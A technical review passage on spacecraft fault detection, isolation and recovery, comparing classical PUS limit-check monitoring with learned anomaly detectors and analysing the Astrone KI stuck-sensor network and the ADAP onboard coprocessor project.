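# Learned Fault Detection Layered over Classical Onboard Monitoring in Spacecraft

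## How spacecraft detect their own faults, and what a learned detector adds

Fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) is the part of a spacecraft's hardware and software that detects a failure, finds the unit responsible and restores a working state. It is usually deterministic. Engineers write fixed limits, logical rules and scripted recoveries before launch, and the onboard computer applies them to telemetry, the measurements (temperatures, currents, rotation rates) that a spacecraft records about itself. These limits, rules and scripts make up the classical layer. Engineers have recently begun to add a learned detector, a trained model that labels incoming measurements as normal or faulty, while keeping the classical layer as a backup.

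### Why a spacecraft has to watch itself

A satellite in low orbit passes over a given ground station for only minutes at a time, and a probe on the far side of the Sun can be out of reach for days. A battery can overheat before contact resumes. ECSS (2025), the newest operability standard from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, therefore requires a spacecraft to continue its normal work without ground contact for a number of days set by each mission, including through failures it can repair on its own. For deep-space missions, the number is typically ten days plus the longest solar conjunction, the period when the Sun blocks the radio link. If the spacecraft cannot repair a failure, it must survive in safe mode, a minimal state in which it stops its mission, keeps itself powered and waits for the ground. The standard recommends that it be able to survive in this mode for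 at least the same ten days plus conjunction.

Onboard monitoring therefore has to handle faults until people can help. In *Starting or stopping the on board monitoring*, a flight procedure for the Herschel space telescope, Manganelli (2010) explains that the ground defines checks that trigger actions on board when the ground cannot intervene.

### From one reading to a recovery

In Europe, the classical layer usually follows the 2016 issue of the Packet Utilization Standard, or PUS (ECSS, 2016). ECSS has since released a revision for public review (ECSS, 2024). The PUS divides the control of a spacecraft into numbered services. *Convolutional neural network design and evaluation* (Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of services used for fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR). Service 12 monitors values, Service 5 reports events, Service 19 links an event to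 a recovery action, and Service 18 runs the recovery script. Service 21 can replace Service 18 when the recovery is a plain sequence of commands.

An invented example shows how the chain works. A battery should stay between 0 and 40 °C. Its heater switch sticks in the "on" position while the battery is at 25 °C, and the temperature starts to climb by a little under one degree a minute. Service 12 samples it every 30 seconds and applies a limit check, which succeeds when the value is no lower than the low limit and no higher than the high one. For about eighteen minutes every check succeeds. Then the readings reach the limit:

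| Time (s) | Reading (°C) | Result of limit check | Consecutive results above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.7 | within | 0 |
| 30 | 40.2 | above | 1 |
| 60 | 39.9 | within | 0 |
| 90 | 40.6 | above | 1 |
| 120 | 41.2 | above | 2 |
| 150 | 41.8 | above | 3 |

Nothing happens at 30 seconds because the engineers have set a persistency of three, meaning that three consecutive samples must agree before the status changes. This keeps one noisy reading from changing the status, and the operability standard forbids FDIR to trigger on a single sample. It also delays detection: with a sampling interval T and a persistency N, the status changes between (N − 1)T and NT after the value crosses the limit and stays beyond it, which is 60 to 90 seconds here.

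At 150 seconds the status becomes "above high limit". The PUS calls this single check, with its limits and count, a parameter monitor. A monitor can also use an expected-value check, which compares a status word with the value it should have, or an optional delta check, which tests whether the change between consecutive readings is within limits. Engineers can also attach a condition so that the computer skips the check while the equipment is off.

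A functional monitor combines several parameter monitors. The battery has two temperature sensors, and the engineers require both to be out of limits (a logical AND, where an OR would require only one) so that one broken sensor cannot start a recovery. If the second sensor reaches the same status one sample later, the functional monitor's check fails at 180 seconds and raises an event. Gallon and colleagues describe persistency as a property of the functional monitor, whereas the PUS text keeps the count in each parameter monitor, but either way a brief excursion does not raise an event. However, with the AND, a dead second sensor would block the alarm.

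Service 5 reports the event to the ground with a severity of informative, low, medium or high. Service 19 receives the same report on board. If an enabled entry in its table links the event to an action, Service 19 releases the action immediately. Here the action starts a Service 18 procedure, which opens a second switch upstream of the heater, reads back the switch position, waits ten minutes and checks that the battery is cooling.

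### From a single unit to safe mode

If the battery is still warming after ten minutes, the problem moves up a level. ECSS requires FDIR to handle each failure at the lowest level that can deal with it and to hand over upward whatever that level cannot solve, with the ground as the last resort. The number of levels and their numbering vary between missions. *Solar Orbiter* (2021), the design paper for the European Sun probe of that name, has five in the table it heads *FDIR hierarchy*:

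| Level | What reacts | What sets it off | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The unit or instrument itself | Built-in tests and internal monitors | Internal to the unit |
| 2 | Central software | Monitors on units, subsystems and payload | Reconfigure the unit or switch to its spare |
| 3 | Central software, through a reconfiguration module | Software alarms | Reboot the processor, or switch to the spare processor and enter survival mode |
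| 4 | Reconfiguration module | Hardware alarms | Switch to the spare processor and enter survival mode |
| 5 | Ground | Ground monitors | Operators run recovery procedures and resume normal work |

The battery procedure would be at level 2. Survival mode is even more basic than safe mode and is used when the spacecraft cannot reach a stable safe mode or cannot guarantee enough telemetry from it.

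Eu:CROPIS, a German Aerospace Center satellite, is a smaller case that shows the full escalation. It steers with magnetic torquers, coils that push against the Earth's magnetic field, and carries two identical control units for them. *Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Bloem, Fey and colleagues, 2018) gives the rules its FDIR software follows. After a minor error, the software may restart the active unit or switch to the backup, but after a severe error it must switch. It may switch only once, and if the backup also fails, the satellite goes into safe mode, which gives operators as much time as possible to work out what happened.

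The operability standard requires safe mode to reach a stable condition from any starting point, without relying on values left over from earlier modes, and to keep a permanent radio link with the ground. Fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) stays active during safe mode, and recovery from safe mode is under ground control, all of which takes time. Chanthery, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues (2019), in *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures*, note that faults at the lower levels are easy to trace because the equipment reports them. At higher levels, the onboard computer may detect only that the attitude sensors disagree, not which one is wrong. It then reconfigures the whole spacecraft, which often takes the spacecraft out of service for several hours to several days.

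### Strengths and blind spots

The classical layer is predictable, as the standards require. The end state of every recovery and the maximum duration of a reconfiguration must both be deterministic. The layer also needs little computation, since a limit check takes two comparisons and a counter. Engineers can test it against its own rules, whereas a trained network has no comparable list of rules to test against. Bloem and colleagues wrote the Eu:CROPIS rules as formulas in temporal logic, a notation for what must always or eventually hold. One formula forbids safe mode while a switch to the backup is still possible. Their software used these formulas to derive tests that are guaranteed to expose certain simple faults in any implementation of the rules.

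The same simplicity causes the weaknesses, of which Gallon and colleagues name two. One is that a fault can develop inside the limits, as the battery's did for eighteen minutes. A sensor stuck at a plausible value is a common case. Tighter limits would help, but ECSS also calls for enough margin between the normal operating range and the limits to prevent false triggering, and a wider margin lets a fault grow further without an alarm.

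Classical monitoring can also miss faults that show only in the relation between signals. A battery at 30 °C is normal, and so is a heater command that reads "off", but a battery that warms steadily while its heater is commanded off is not. Functional monitors combine only the pass-or-fail results of individual checks, so two readings just inside their limits count as two passes, even if they are abnormal together. Delta checks and conditional checks catch some of these faults, but only where an engineer foresaw the relation and wrote a rule for it.

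Many of these faults are eventually detected, when they push some other value out of limits. By then the fault has spread, and the alarm tends to come from a higher level, where the response is more disruptive. Some faults may never be detected this way. At least one satellite has lost an antenna whose temperatures were within limits at the time.

### Three kinds of learned detector

A learned detector usually takes in a window, a short stretch of recent telemetry from several signals, so it can in principle cover both blind spots. Detectors differ in how they use the window.

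Direct classification maps the window directly to a label such as "normal" or "faulty". The model learns from examples of both, and since real faults are rare, engineers generally have to simulate them or inject them into good data. It is hard to predict how the model will classify a fault unlike any in its training set.

A forecasting detector predicts the next values from the preceding ones. The spacecraft compares each prediction with the measurement and raises an alarm when the error exceeds a threshold. The model can train on normal data alone. Suppose it predicts a steady 25 °C for the battery with its heater off, and the threshold is 1.5 degrees. The stuck heater would push the error past the threshold in about two minutes, whereas the classical chain would take about twenty. However, if a model relies heavily on the latest readings, its predictions will follow a slow drift, and the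 error at each step will stay small.

Reconstruction also compares a model's output with the actual data, but the model reproduces the window it has just received instead of predicting the next one. The usual model is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. After training on normal data, it rebuilds normal windows well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests a fault. The error may just as well come from normal behavior missing from the training data, such as a rarely used operating mode. Forecasting models have the same weakness.

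Gallon and colleagues group forecasting with reconstruction and compare both with direct classification. A classifier is opaque from input to verdict. In the other two methods, only the step that predicts or rebuilds the signal is opaque, and the verdict comes from a simple threshold that engineers can inspect, which is one reason the space field has favoured them. A classifier is easier to connect to the PUS, though, because its label can go into the chain much like any other status value, and the main decision is where to put it. How a reconstruction error should interact with persistency needs more work. One likely difficulty is that an odd sample stays in the window for many steps, so three large errors in a row may all come from the same reading.

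### Counting alarms

A missed fault is a real fault that a detector does not report, and a false alarm is a report with no fault behind it. Take 10,000 windows of invented test data, 100 of them faulty:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 80 | 20 (missed faults) |
| No fault | 40 (false alarms) | 9,860 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are real faults, 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of real faults that raise an alarm, 80 out of 100, or 80%. Accuracy is 99.4%, only slightly above the 99% that a detector would score if it never raised an alarm.

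Precision also depends on how common faults are in the test. If only 10 of the 10,000 windows were faulty, the same detector would catch about 8 and still raise about 40 false alarms, so its precision would drop to roughly 17%. Test sets often contain a far higher share of faulty windows than a healthy spacecraft produces, so precision can be much lower in orbit than in ground tests.

Faults last for an interval, and Gallon and colleagues argue that the overlap between the real interval and the flagged one is more informative than a score for each sample. For example, a detector that flags every other sample of a fault has a per-sample recall of 50%, but it would never trigger a response with a persistency of three, which requires three consecutive flagged samples.

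### What an alarm may set off

How much harm a false alarm does depends on the detector's authority, meaning what its output is allowed to trigger. Authority has three grades, all of which can be expressed in the PUS.

If the detector can only report, its alarm becomes a Service 5 event with no enabled entry in Service 19. Operators read it at the next contact, so a false alarm takes some of their attention, but a correct alarm does not help a spacecraft in the middle of ten days without contact.

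With recovery after further checks, the spacecraft acts on the detector's alarm only if another check also indicates a fault. The detector's output might be one of two parameter monitors that must both fail before recovery starts, or the recovery procedure might begin by confirming the fault another way. This filters out false alarms, but if the second check is an ordinary limit check on the same signal, the spacecraft will again wait until the value goes out of limits, and the early warning is lost.

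Under immediate recovery, an alarm is enough on its own to trigger the recovery action. The detector in the table above raised an alarm on 0.4% of normal windows. At one window every 30 seconds, that is about twelve false alarms a day, which is tolerable if they are only logged but far too many if each one triggers a hardware action. Under rules like those of Eu:CROPIS, even a single false alarm could use up the one permitted switch to the backup unit, and the next real error on that unit could put the satellite into safe mode.

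Because the grade is set largely by table entries that the ground can change by telecommand, a mission could start a detector at report-only and raise its grade later. There is not yet European guidance on when that would be justified. *Towards the standardization of FDIR in Europe* (Rosa, Radu and Girouart, 2024) reported that the new issue of the European FDIR handbook would leave out AI-based FDIR because ongoing projects had not yet provided enough information.

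### Two meanings of fallback

Engineers call the classical layer the fallback for a learned detector, and they can mean two different things by it.

They may mean that both run side by side and the limit checks catch what the learned detector misses. This works only for faults that eventually drive a monitored value out of limits, and only at the classical layer's usual speed. It does not prevent false alarms, because finding a value within limits cannot stop a recovery that the learned detector has already started. Running two detectors on one fault also fits poorly with the ECSS operability standard, under which a single failure should trigger a single surveillance function. Designers have to make sure that an early learned alarm and a later limit alarm do not start conflicting recoveries.

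Or they may mean that the classical layer carries on alone once the learned detector is off. The standard directly supports this. It requires that the ground be able to disable any onboard FDIR function by telecommand, except passive hardware such as fuses, without harming the rest of the system. In normal modes, the disabled function stays off until the ground enables it again. But a person or another monitor first has to detect that the learned detector is misbehaving. The classical layer also has to be complete without it. If designers have widened a limit or dropped a check because the learned detector covered that fault, switching the detector off leaves the spacecraft less protected than if it had never had one.

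## Astrone KI: a neural network inside the standard monitoring chain

Astrone KI (KI is German for AI) is a design for a small spacecraft that would explore an asteroid or comet by taking off, flying close to the ground and landing somewhere else without help from Earth. Airbus Defence and Space worked on the concept with the universities of Stuttgart and Dresden and the company Astos Solutions, with funding from the German economics ministry. The vehicle exists only in simulation. Gallon and colleagues, who work at Airbus and Delft University of Technology, used the simulation to test a neural network that raises its alarms through the Packet Utilization Standard (PUS), in the same chain of services that handles ordinary limit checks. When they published the study in 2025, they knew of no earlier time-series detector that worked jointly with a spacecraft's onboard fault detection, isolation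 and recovery (FDIR).

### Sensors that freeze inside their limits

The network monitors a three-axis accelerometer, which measures acceleration, and a three-axis gyroscope, which measures rotation. Either sensor can fail by producing a stuck value, an output that stays the same while the vehicle's motion changes.

A limit check usually misses a stuck value because the reading was normal when it froze. Suppose a gyroscope's limits are ±5 degrees per second, and it freezes while the vehicle is turning at 0.5. When the vehicle stops turning, the reading stays at 0.5 and passes every check.

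A frozen reading does harm because its error accumulates in the navigation software. Martin, Caroselli and colleagues, in *Pioneering the Small Bodies Frontiers*, describe a system that adds up the gyroscope and accelerometer readings over time to estimate the vehicle's attitude, velocity and position. With the frozen gyroscope, the attitude estimate would drift by half a degree every second. With a frozen accelerometer, a constant error a in the reading becomes a position error of ½at² after time t. An error of 0.001 m/s² would put the position estimate off by 1.8 metres after a minute, and the simulated flights rise no higher than about 10 metres.

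The navigation system corrects its estimates with a flash LiDAR, a laser sensor whose successive scans of the ground show how far the vehicle has moved. These corrections would slow the drift, but they arrive less often than the inertial readings, and Martin and colleagues found them less reliable over very flat ground.

Eventually the error pushes some other monitored value out of limits, and the classical layer responds at a higher level, with a more drastic recovery than restarting one sensor. *Machine Learning-based vs Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues, 2024) explains that this made stuck values a suitable test. A learned detector could find the fault earlier, and if it failed to, the classical layer would still catch the consequences. The team considered the network too experimental for operational use, and stuck values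 let them try it on an important function "without loading it with critical decision power" (Gallon and colleagues, 2025).

That argument applies only to missed faults, since the classical layer cannot stop a false alarm from restarting a healthy sensor.

### How much a simple rule could catch

A working sensor is slightly noisy, so its output rarely repeats exactly. If the output stays perfectly constant for many samples, a rule that looks for zero change could detect the freeze without a neural network. A frozen value with measurement noise on top is harder to detect because it jitters around a constant, much as a healthy signal does when the vehicle is moving steadily.

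The 2024 comparison by Gallon and colleagues gives an idea of how far rules would go. They trained a single decision tree, a series of at most six yes-or-no questions about each sample. They set it up to follow three conditions that a person might use: the value is far outside its normal range, the signal has just jumped, or the signal has stopped changing. The tree only had to learn the numerical thresholds. They trained it on gyroscope data and applied it unchanged to data from the noisier accelerometer.

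| Model | Gyroscope precision | Gyroscope recall | Accelerometer precision | Accelerometer recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Neural network | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

All the faults the tree missed were frozen values with noise. The network caught many of these, though they also accounted for most of its misses. The network's advantage over the tree therefore lies almost entirely in the noisy cases, and its value depends on how often real sensors fail that way. The team still thought the tree was more likely to be used in flight, because engineers can inspect its rules and work out where it will fail. However, they continued with the network because it performed better and could analyse both sensors together.

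### What goes into the network and what comes out

To train the network, the team simulated flights of about 100 metres in different directions from one starting point, each with a take-off, a cruise and a landing. They injected faults at random times. A signal could freeze at its last value or jump to a random value and freeze there. The fault could affect one axis or all three, with or without noise. Each fault lasted 3 to 11 seconds (30 to 110 samples, at one sample every 0.1 seconds), with about 30 seconds (305 samples) between faults. The dataset has about 28 million data points, with labels that mark exactly when each sensor was faulty.

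The model is a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters along a signal and learns to detect local shapes such as a jump or a flat stretch. Gallon and colleagues preferred it to a recurrent network, the usual choice for time series, because it generally needs fewer parameters and can run its calculations in parallel, both of which matter on a spacecraft's limited hardware.

For each sensor, the network receives the latest 180 samples, or 18 seconds of data. Each sample consists of six numbers: the readings on the three axes and their derivatives, or rates of change from one sample to the next. The derivative makes a freeze easier to detect because it drops to zero when the signal freezes, or oscillates around zero if there is noise. If the signal jumps to a random value before freezing, the derivative spikes first.

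The data also need scaling before they reach the network. Ordinary scaling divides by the standard deviation of the whole dataset. Because some of the random values are enormous, this would squeeze the normal readings into a nearly flat line and make a healthy signal look much like a noisy frozen one. The team therefore calculated the scaling only from data between the 33rd and 90th percentiles, and used the optimisation to set those two bounds.

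Each sensor has its own branch of convolutional filters. A joint stage combines the two branches, because one signal alone can be ambiguous. During straight flight, the gyroscope output may be flat because the vehicle is not rotating. The accelerometer output should still vary, as the gravity of an irregular body changes from place to place. By combining the signals, the network can learn to distinguish straight flight from a frozen gyroscope, which a standard functional monitor could not do.

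For every new sample, the network outputs two flags, one for each sensor, which are 1 for a fault and 0 for normal operation. It does not report the type of freeze or the axis, because the recovery would be the same in every case. Each sensor has its own flag so that the recovery acts on the right one.

### An event or a parameter monitor

The team considered two places where the flags could enter the PUS chain. In one design, a flag of 1 counts as an event, so a single positive output from the network is enough to start the recovery.

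In the other design, a parameter monitor checks the flag against an expected value of 0, and a functional monitor raises the event only when that check has failed for the full persistency.

Gallon and colleagues chose the parameter monitor mainly because of its persistency. The network produces 36,000 outputs per sensor in an hour of flight, and if each could trigger an event directly, one wrong output would restart a healthy sensor. They eventually set the persistency to 27 samples, so 26 consecutive wrong flags followed by a 0 have no effect.

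Their other reason was that the PUS already includes commands to disable a parameter monitor or a functional monitor, so operators can cut the network off from recovery with a procedure they already know. This argument is weaker than the first, since operators could also have done this in the event design by disabling the Service 19 entry that links the event to a recovery.

Persistency is not independent confirmation of a fault, however. The network's window moves forward one sample at a time, so the first and last of 27 consecutive windows share 154 of their 180 samples. If something in the data causes a wrong result in one window, it may well do so in all 27. The detector is still allowed to start a recovery with no other evidence if its flag lasts 2.7 seconds.

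Because the expected value is 0, the monitor could also miss a failure of the detector itself. In Astrone KI, the network would run on a dedicated AI module, separate from the main computer. If that module crashed and left the flag at 0, the monitor would report a healthy sensor indefinitely. To prevent this, the module could increment a counter with each new result, and an ordinary delta check would fail when the counter stopped. The published design does not include such a check, so the operators might not find out that they were relying on the classical layer alone.

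### Keeping the two layers from colliding

Once the network is connected, two monitoring chains can react to the same frozen sensor. The network's chain restarts or replaces the sensor, while a higher-level monitor may later reconfigure the whole attitude control system. If the second reaction begins before the first has finished, the spacecraft carries out two recoveries at once and gains little from the early detection.

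Gallon and colleagues do not give a timing rule for avoiding this. The following one is an inference from their design, with all times in seconds:

d + p + r < w

- d is the detection delay, from the freeze to the first flag in an unbroken run.
- p is the persistency, converted to time.
- r is the recovery time, from the event until the sensor works again and the navigation error has stopped growing.
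- w is the time from the freeze until the higher-level monitor triggers, including that monitor's own persistency.

The study provides two of these values. With 27 samples at 0.1 seconds each, p is 2.7 seconds. The detection delay is most often under 5 samples, so d is usually less than 0.5 seconds. The recovery would therefore start about 3.2 seconds after the freeze.

The team published no figure for r, but they left 305 samples between faults, partly to allow for a recovery in progress, which suggests an allowance of up to 30 seconds. If recovery took that long, the higher-level monitor would have to wait about 34 seconds. If restarting the sensor took only 5 seconds, a wait of a little over 8 seconds would be enough.

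The value of w depends on how wrong the frozen reading is. Suppose that the higher-level monitor has a limit of 5 degrees on the attitude error and a persistency of 3 seconds. It would trigger after 13 seconds for the gyroscope that froze at 0.5 degrees per second, but after 103 seconds if the gyroscope had frozen at 0.05 degrees per second. So the condition is hardest to meet for the largest errors, which are also the most dangerous.

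Designers who cannot meet the condition have three options, each with a drawback. They can increase the persistency of the higher-level monitor, but the classical layer will then respond more slowly to every fault that the network misses. They can suspend the higher-level monitor while the sensor recovers, but they need a time limit in case the recovery fails. Or they can use fewer than 27 samples and accept more false recoveries. The vehicle's height also sets an upper bound on w, because a craft flying a few metres above a comet has to correct a bad attitude estimate before it touches the ground.

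All of this assumes that Service 12 reads the flag at every simulator step, the rate at which the team tuned the persistency of 27. According to the study, onboard FDIR typically checks accelerometers and gyroscopes less than once per second. At one reading per second, a persistency of 27 would take 27 seconds, and in the example above the higher-level monitor would trigger first. Engineers could bring the delay back to about 3 seconds by reducing the count to 3, but the monitor would then skip nine out of ten flags, and three wrong flags that fell on consecutive readings would be enough to start a recovery.

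### Tuning for few false recoveries

Ordinary precision and recall count individual samples, but a spacecraft is affected only when a recovery starts. Gallon and colleagues therefore redefined both measures. Reaction precision is the share of triggered recoveries that respond to a real fault. Reaction recall is the number of faults that correctly trigger a recovery, divided by the sum of that number and the number of faults the network never flags.

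They then searched for the combination of network settings, scaling bounds and persistency that gave the best overall score. For each sensor, with P for reaction precision and R for reaction recall, the score is:

F = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

The overall score is the average for the two sensors. The constant β sets the balance between precision and recall, and the team chose 0.5, which favours precision. For example, a detector with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.85 scores 0.96, while one with those values swapped scores 0.87.

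This preference makes sense because the classical layer should catch a missed freeze in time, whereas an unnecessary recovery interrupts the mission and could lead to safe mode. A different fault could justify the opposite choice. Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues (2026) put recall first in *Onboard-Targeted Segmentation of Straylight in Space Camera Sensors*, a later study of stray sunlight in the vehicle's navigation camera. There, a false alarm only causes the navigation software to ignore some good pixels, while a missed flare can corrupt its position estimate.

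Including persistency in the search could favor a very high value that scores well by missing short faults and detecting only long, easy ones. The team therefore also checked how many faults the network missed, how late it detected the others and how long its false flags lasted. The final value of 27 is just below the length of the shortest injected fault, 30 samples, so the persistency does not rule out detecting any of them.

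### Results

The network did better on the accelerometer than on the gyroscope:

| Measure | Accelerometer | Gyroscope |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction precision | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reaction recall | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Faults with no flag at all | 5.0% | 13.8% |
| Faults during which the flag switched on and off | 10.8% | 7.0% |

Most of the false flags lasted less than 27 samples, so the persistency check filtered them out. This supports the choice of a parameter monitor, because each of these flags would have triggered a recovery in the event design. Some false flags lasted 30 to 110 samples, the same range as the injected faults. A freeze in one sensor may sometimes set off the other sensor's flag. The study does not examine this possibility, which matters because the spacecraft would then restart the healthy sensor and leave the frozen one running.

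The team compared the gyroscope results with those of a drone fault detector that Wang and colleagues published in 2024. That detector caught 99.1% of faults, compared with 85% for the Astrone KI network, but it had a higher false positive rate, 1.1% compared with 0.57%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different data and the Astrone KI figures count recoveries. The difference is consistent with the decision to give up some recall for precision.

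### Problems with the scores

The recall figure leaves out faults that the network flags too briefly to start recovery. Recovery requires 27 flagged samples in a row, and the team's definitions count a fault with only shorter runs of flags as neither a success nor a miss. The published numbers imply that roughly 80 of 1,000 gyroscope faults fall into this group. The network never flagged 138 of the 1,000. If recall is 0.85, those 138 are 15% of the faults in the calculation, which therefore covers only about 920.

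On this estimate, about 780 of the 1,000 gyroscope faults would trigger a recovery, or 78%, not 85%. Because the published recall is rounded, the true share could be from about 75% to 81%. The same calculation for the accelerometer leaves no faults unaccounted for, although rounding could hide several percent.

The shortest faults last 30 samples, so a persistency of 27 leaves the network only 3 samples in which to detect the freeze. Delays of under 5 samples are the most common, but a delay of 4 is already too long for these faults. The delay matters less if a sensor stays frozen until someone restarts it, because the network then has more time to produce an unbroken run of flags.

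Long faults raise a different problem. The longest fault in the training data is 110 samples and the window is 180, so every faulty training window also contained at least 70 samples from outside the fault. If a sensor freezes and the network does not flag it within 11 seconds, the windows begin to differ from anything in training, and after 18 seconds they contain only frozen data. Gallon and colleagues expect the detector to generalise to faults of very different durations, but they do not report testing it on faults longer than those in training.

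The scores also combine easy and hard faults. Some of the random values lie so far outside the normal range that an ordinary limit check would catch them within a few samples. The network is needed only for faults that stay within the limits, but the study does not report separate results for them. Recall for these faults is probably lower than the overall figure, since the 2024 comparison found that noisy frozen values caused most of the missed detections.

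A more general weakness is that the validation data came from the same simulator as the training data, with the same sensor models, flight patterns and types of injected fault. The study also does not describe a test set held out from tuning. Its scores therefore show that the network learned the simulator's version of a stuck value, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would perform on a real gyroscope whose noise differs from the model. In the 2024 comparison, the team warned that even a slight shift in the input data could require retraining a neural network, and in 2025 they proposed testing the detector on sensors from several manufacturers.

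It is unclear how much the terrain matters. In an earlier version of the study, *Convolutional Neural Network Design and Evaluation*, Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues (2024) assumed a flat asteroid surface. The 2025 version describes a surface taken from a full asteroid model but reports exactly the same network settings and scores. Either the change had no effect on the data or the published scores come from only one of the two surfaces.

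The precision figure also depends on how often faults occur, which in the simulation is roughly every 30 to 40 seconds. A real sensor may never freeze, so a mission would need to know the number of false alarms per hour of healthy flight.

Finally, the study does not report how many of the gyroscope faults missed by the network the classical layer caught, or how long it took. The team writes that conventional methods can always identify a stuck value indirectly as its consequences spread, and the whole case for favouring precision depends on this claim. The simulator includes a PUS-based FDIR module, so it should be possible to test this. The result could be unfavourable, because a sensor that freezes close to its true reading causes an error that grows slowly, and if noise also hides the freeze from the network, both layers may be late.

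### Tests on hardware

The team ran the network on two boards suitable for use in space, whose chips combine processors with programmable logic, after reducing the model from 414 kilobytes to 191 for one board and 135 for the other. The detection scores matched those from the desktop computer. One inference took 0.95 milliseconds on the Zynq UltraScale+ board and 1.18 on the Versal, about 1% of the 100 milliseconds between samples. Computing power is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle for a detector of this size.

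The test measured the detector's speed, but not how it behaves as part of a spacecraft. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) explains the difference. Timing a program on a flight processor shows that it runs and what resources it uses. In a processor-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the processor to a simulator, so the program's decisions affect the data it receives next. A hardware-in-the-loop test adds real sensors, actuators and control boards.

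For Astrone KI, the difference matters because a recovery changes the network's input. After a restart, the sensor may send no data for a while, and its first readings may jump. The network could classify that jump as a new fault and start the recovery again. Only a closed-loop test would show whether the timing condition holds, because it would include the recovery and the delay in passing data between the AI module and the main computer. Gallon and colleagues called for testing the hardware with a full simulator or real components, and named a flying mission as the final goal.

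Later publications from the project do not describe such a test of the fault detector. The Astrone team built a processor-in-the-loop setup, which Martin and colleagues presented in 2023, for the navigation and guidance software. The University of Dresden used a setup of this kind to test its navigation algorithms, according to the abstract of its final report, *Verbundvorhaben*. The abstract of the University of Stuttgart's final report, *Astrone-KI*, covers flight planning, landing-site detection and emergency landings. Neither abstract mentions the stuck-value network.

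In their 2026 camera study, Gallon and colleagues still described Astrone KI as a concept vehicle. They cited a separate benchmark, run on the same two types of board, as evidence that the stuck-value network can run in real time. For the camera network, they listed hardware-in-the-loop testing as future work. Another European project, AI4FDIR, may reach that stage first. The German company OHB leads it with funding from the European Space Agency, and its partners plan to validate learned fault detection for telecommunications satellites in simulators and with hardware in the loop, according to *AI4FDIR*, the project page of fortiss, one of the research institutes involved.

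## ADAP: a separate processor tested on real satellite failures

The Astrone KI team trained and tested its network on simulated flights, while ADAP (Anomaly Detection – Anomaly Prognosis) used telemetry from satellites in orbit. Airbus Defence and Space finished the ADAP project in 2023 with funding from the European Space Agency (ESA). Its partners were the electronics company Evoleo and the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits. The data came from four sister satellites with identical platforms. It totaled 20 years of telemetry, or 2 terabytes, according to *Anomalies Detection And Prognosis Status for Implementation on the Edge* (Ales, 2023), a set of slides from the Airbus study manager.

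The team tested its detectors on three failures: a disturbed attitude sensor, a destroyed antenna and a damaged solar array. The first two happened in orbit, and the team simulated the third. According to Airbus' *ADAP Project Executive Summary Report* (2023), the classical layer had struggled to detect or isolate all three kinds of failure. The selection therefore favours the learned detectors, and the results don't show how they would compare with the classical layer on faults that limit checks handle well.

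### A second computer beside the main one

*AI-based Anomaly Detection and Prognosis for P/F intelligence and autonomy* (Ales, 2021) explains why a separate processor was chosen. A small network can run on the type of processor already used in classical onboard computers, but it takes computing time from the other software, and this approach would not scale to a detector that monitors hundreds or thousands of parameters. Airbus also expected a coprocessor to reach orbit sooner because it could fly as an extra payload on someone else's mission.

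The team designed ADAP for CHICS, an onboard computer that Evoleo and Airbus were developing from commercial parts for small satellites. Its main chip, a Zynq UltraScale+, combines several processor cores with programmable logic. *Dependable MPSoC Framework for Mixed Criticality Applications* (Costa Amorim, Martins and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that divides this chip in two. Critical software runs on a pair of real-time cores that execute the same instructions in step, so that a mismatch reveals an error. Less critical programs run on faster cores under a hypervisor, software that gives each program its own operating system and region of memory. A second, more radiation-resistant chip monitors the first and can reset parts of it.

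In ADAP, a supervisor program runs on the real-time cores and the trained models run in the partitions. Koch, Krstova and colleagues, in *On-Board Anomaly Detection on a Flight-Ready System*, describe the exchange with the spacecraft's main computer, which uses PUS packets:

1. The main computer boots the coprocessor and sends the parameters that the models need.
2. It sends new telemetry, which the supervisor writes to a buffer.
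3. The supervisor notifies the right model, which passes the heavy arithmetic to an accelerator in the programmable logic.
4. The model returns its result to the supervisor, which reports any anomaly to the main computer.

The main computer can then log the alarm or start a recovery, so a mission could give the detector any of the three grades of authority.

Because of this separation, the limit checks on the main computer continue if a model crashes, but they run alone until the model is back. In *Deterministic COTS based OBC for high performance and mixed criticality applications*, Hari Krishnan (2022) reports that the default way of starting the partitions takes 20 to 25 seconds. A faster method takes one or two seconds, but then a fault in one partition forces all of them to restart. Costa Amorim and colleagues aimed for CHICS to be available more than 98.75% of the time, which would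 allow about four and a half days of downtime a year.

Because the supervisor reports only anomalies, the main computer could receive no reports either when the spacecraft is healthy or when the model has stopped working. Astrone KI has the same problem if its flag is stuck at 0. ADAP can solve this more easily because the supervisor can expect a result for every batch of telemetry it passes on, and CHICS has watchdog timers and heartbeat checks that detect unresponsive software. These checks would not catch a model that returns wrong results on time, as the antenna detector later did.

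Koch and colleagues took their measurements on an evaluation board with the same type of chip, running without a main computer. A Python program stood in for the spacecraft's software. The board drew about 5 watts at its peak, and running a model added at most a third of a watt. ESA had hoped to bring the technology to level 6 on its nine-level readiness scale, but its project page, *Machine Learning-based on board autonomy, failure prognostics and detection*, lists level 5 as achieved.

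Ales describes the demonstration as fully integrated with the PUS and with FDIR management. This seems to conflict with the Astrone KI team's statement that they knew of no earlier time-series detector working jointly with onboard FDIR, possibly because the published ADAP tests score only the alarms and none includes a recovery.

### A sensor confused by cold air

The four satellites measured their pitch and roll with a sensor that detects the edge of the Earth, where the warm planet meets cold space. In winter, the upper atmosphere became so cold that the sensor could no longer detect this edge clearly. Its measurements became noisy and the attitude estimate became inaccurate. All four satellites had the problem at the same time of year and over the same latitudes.

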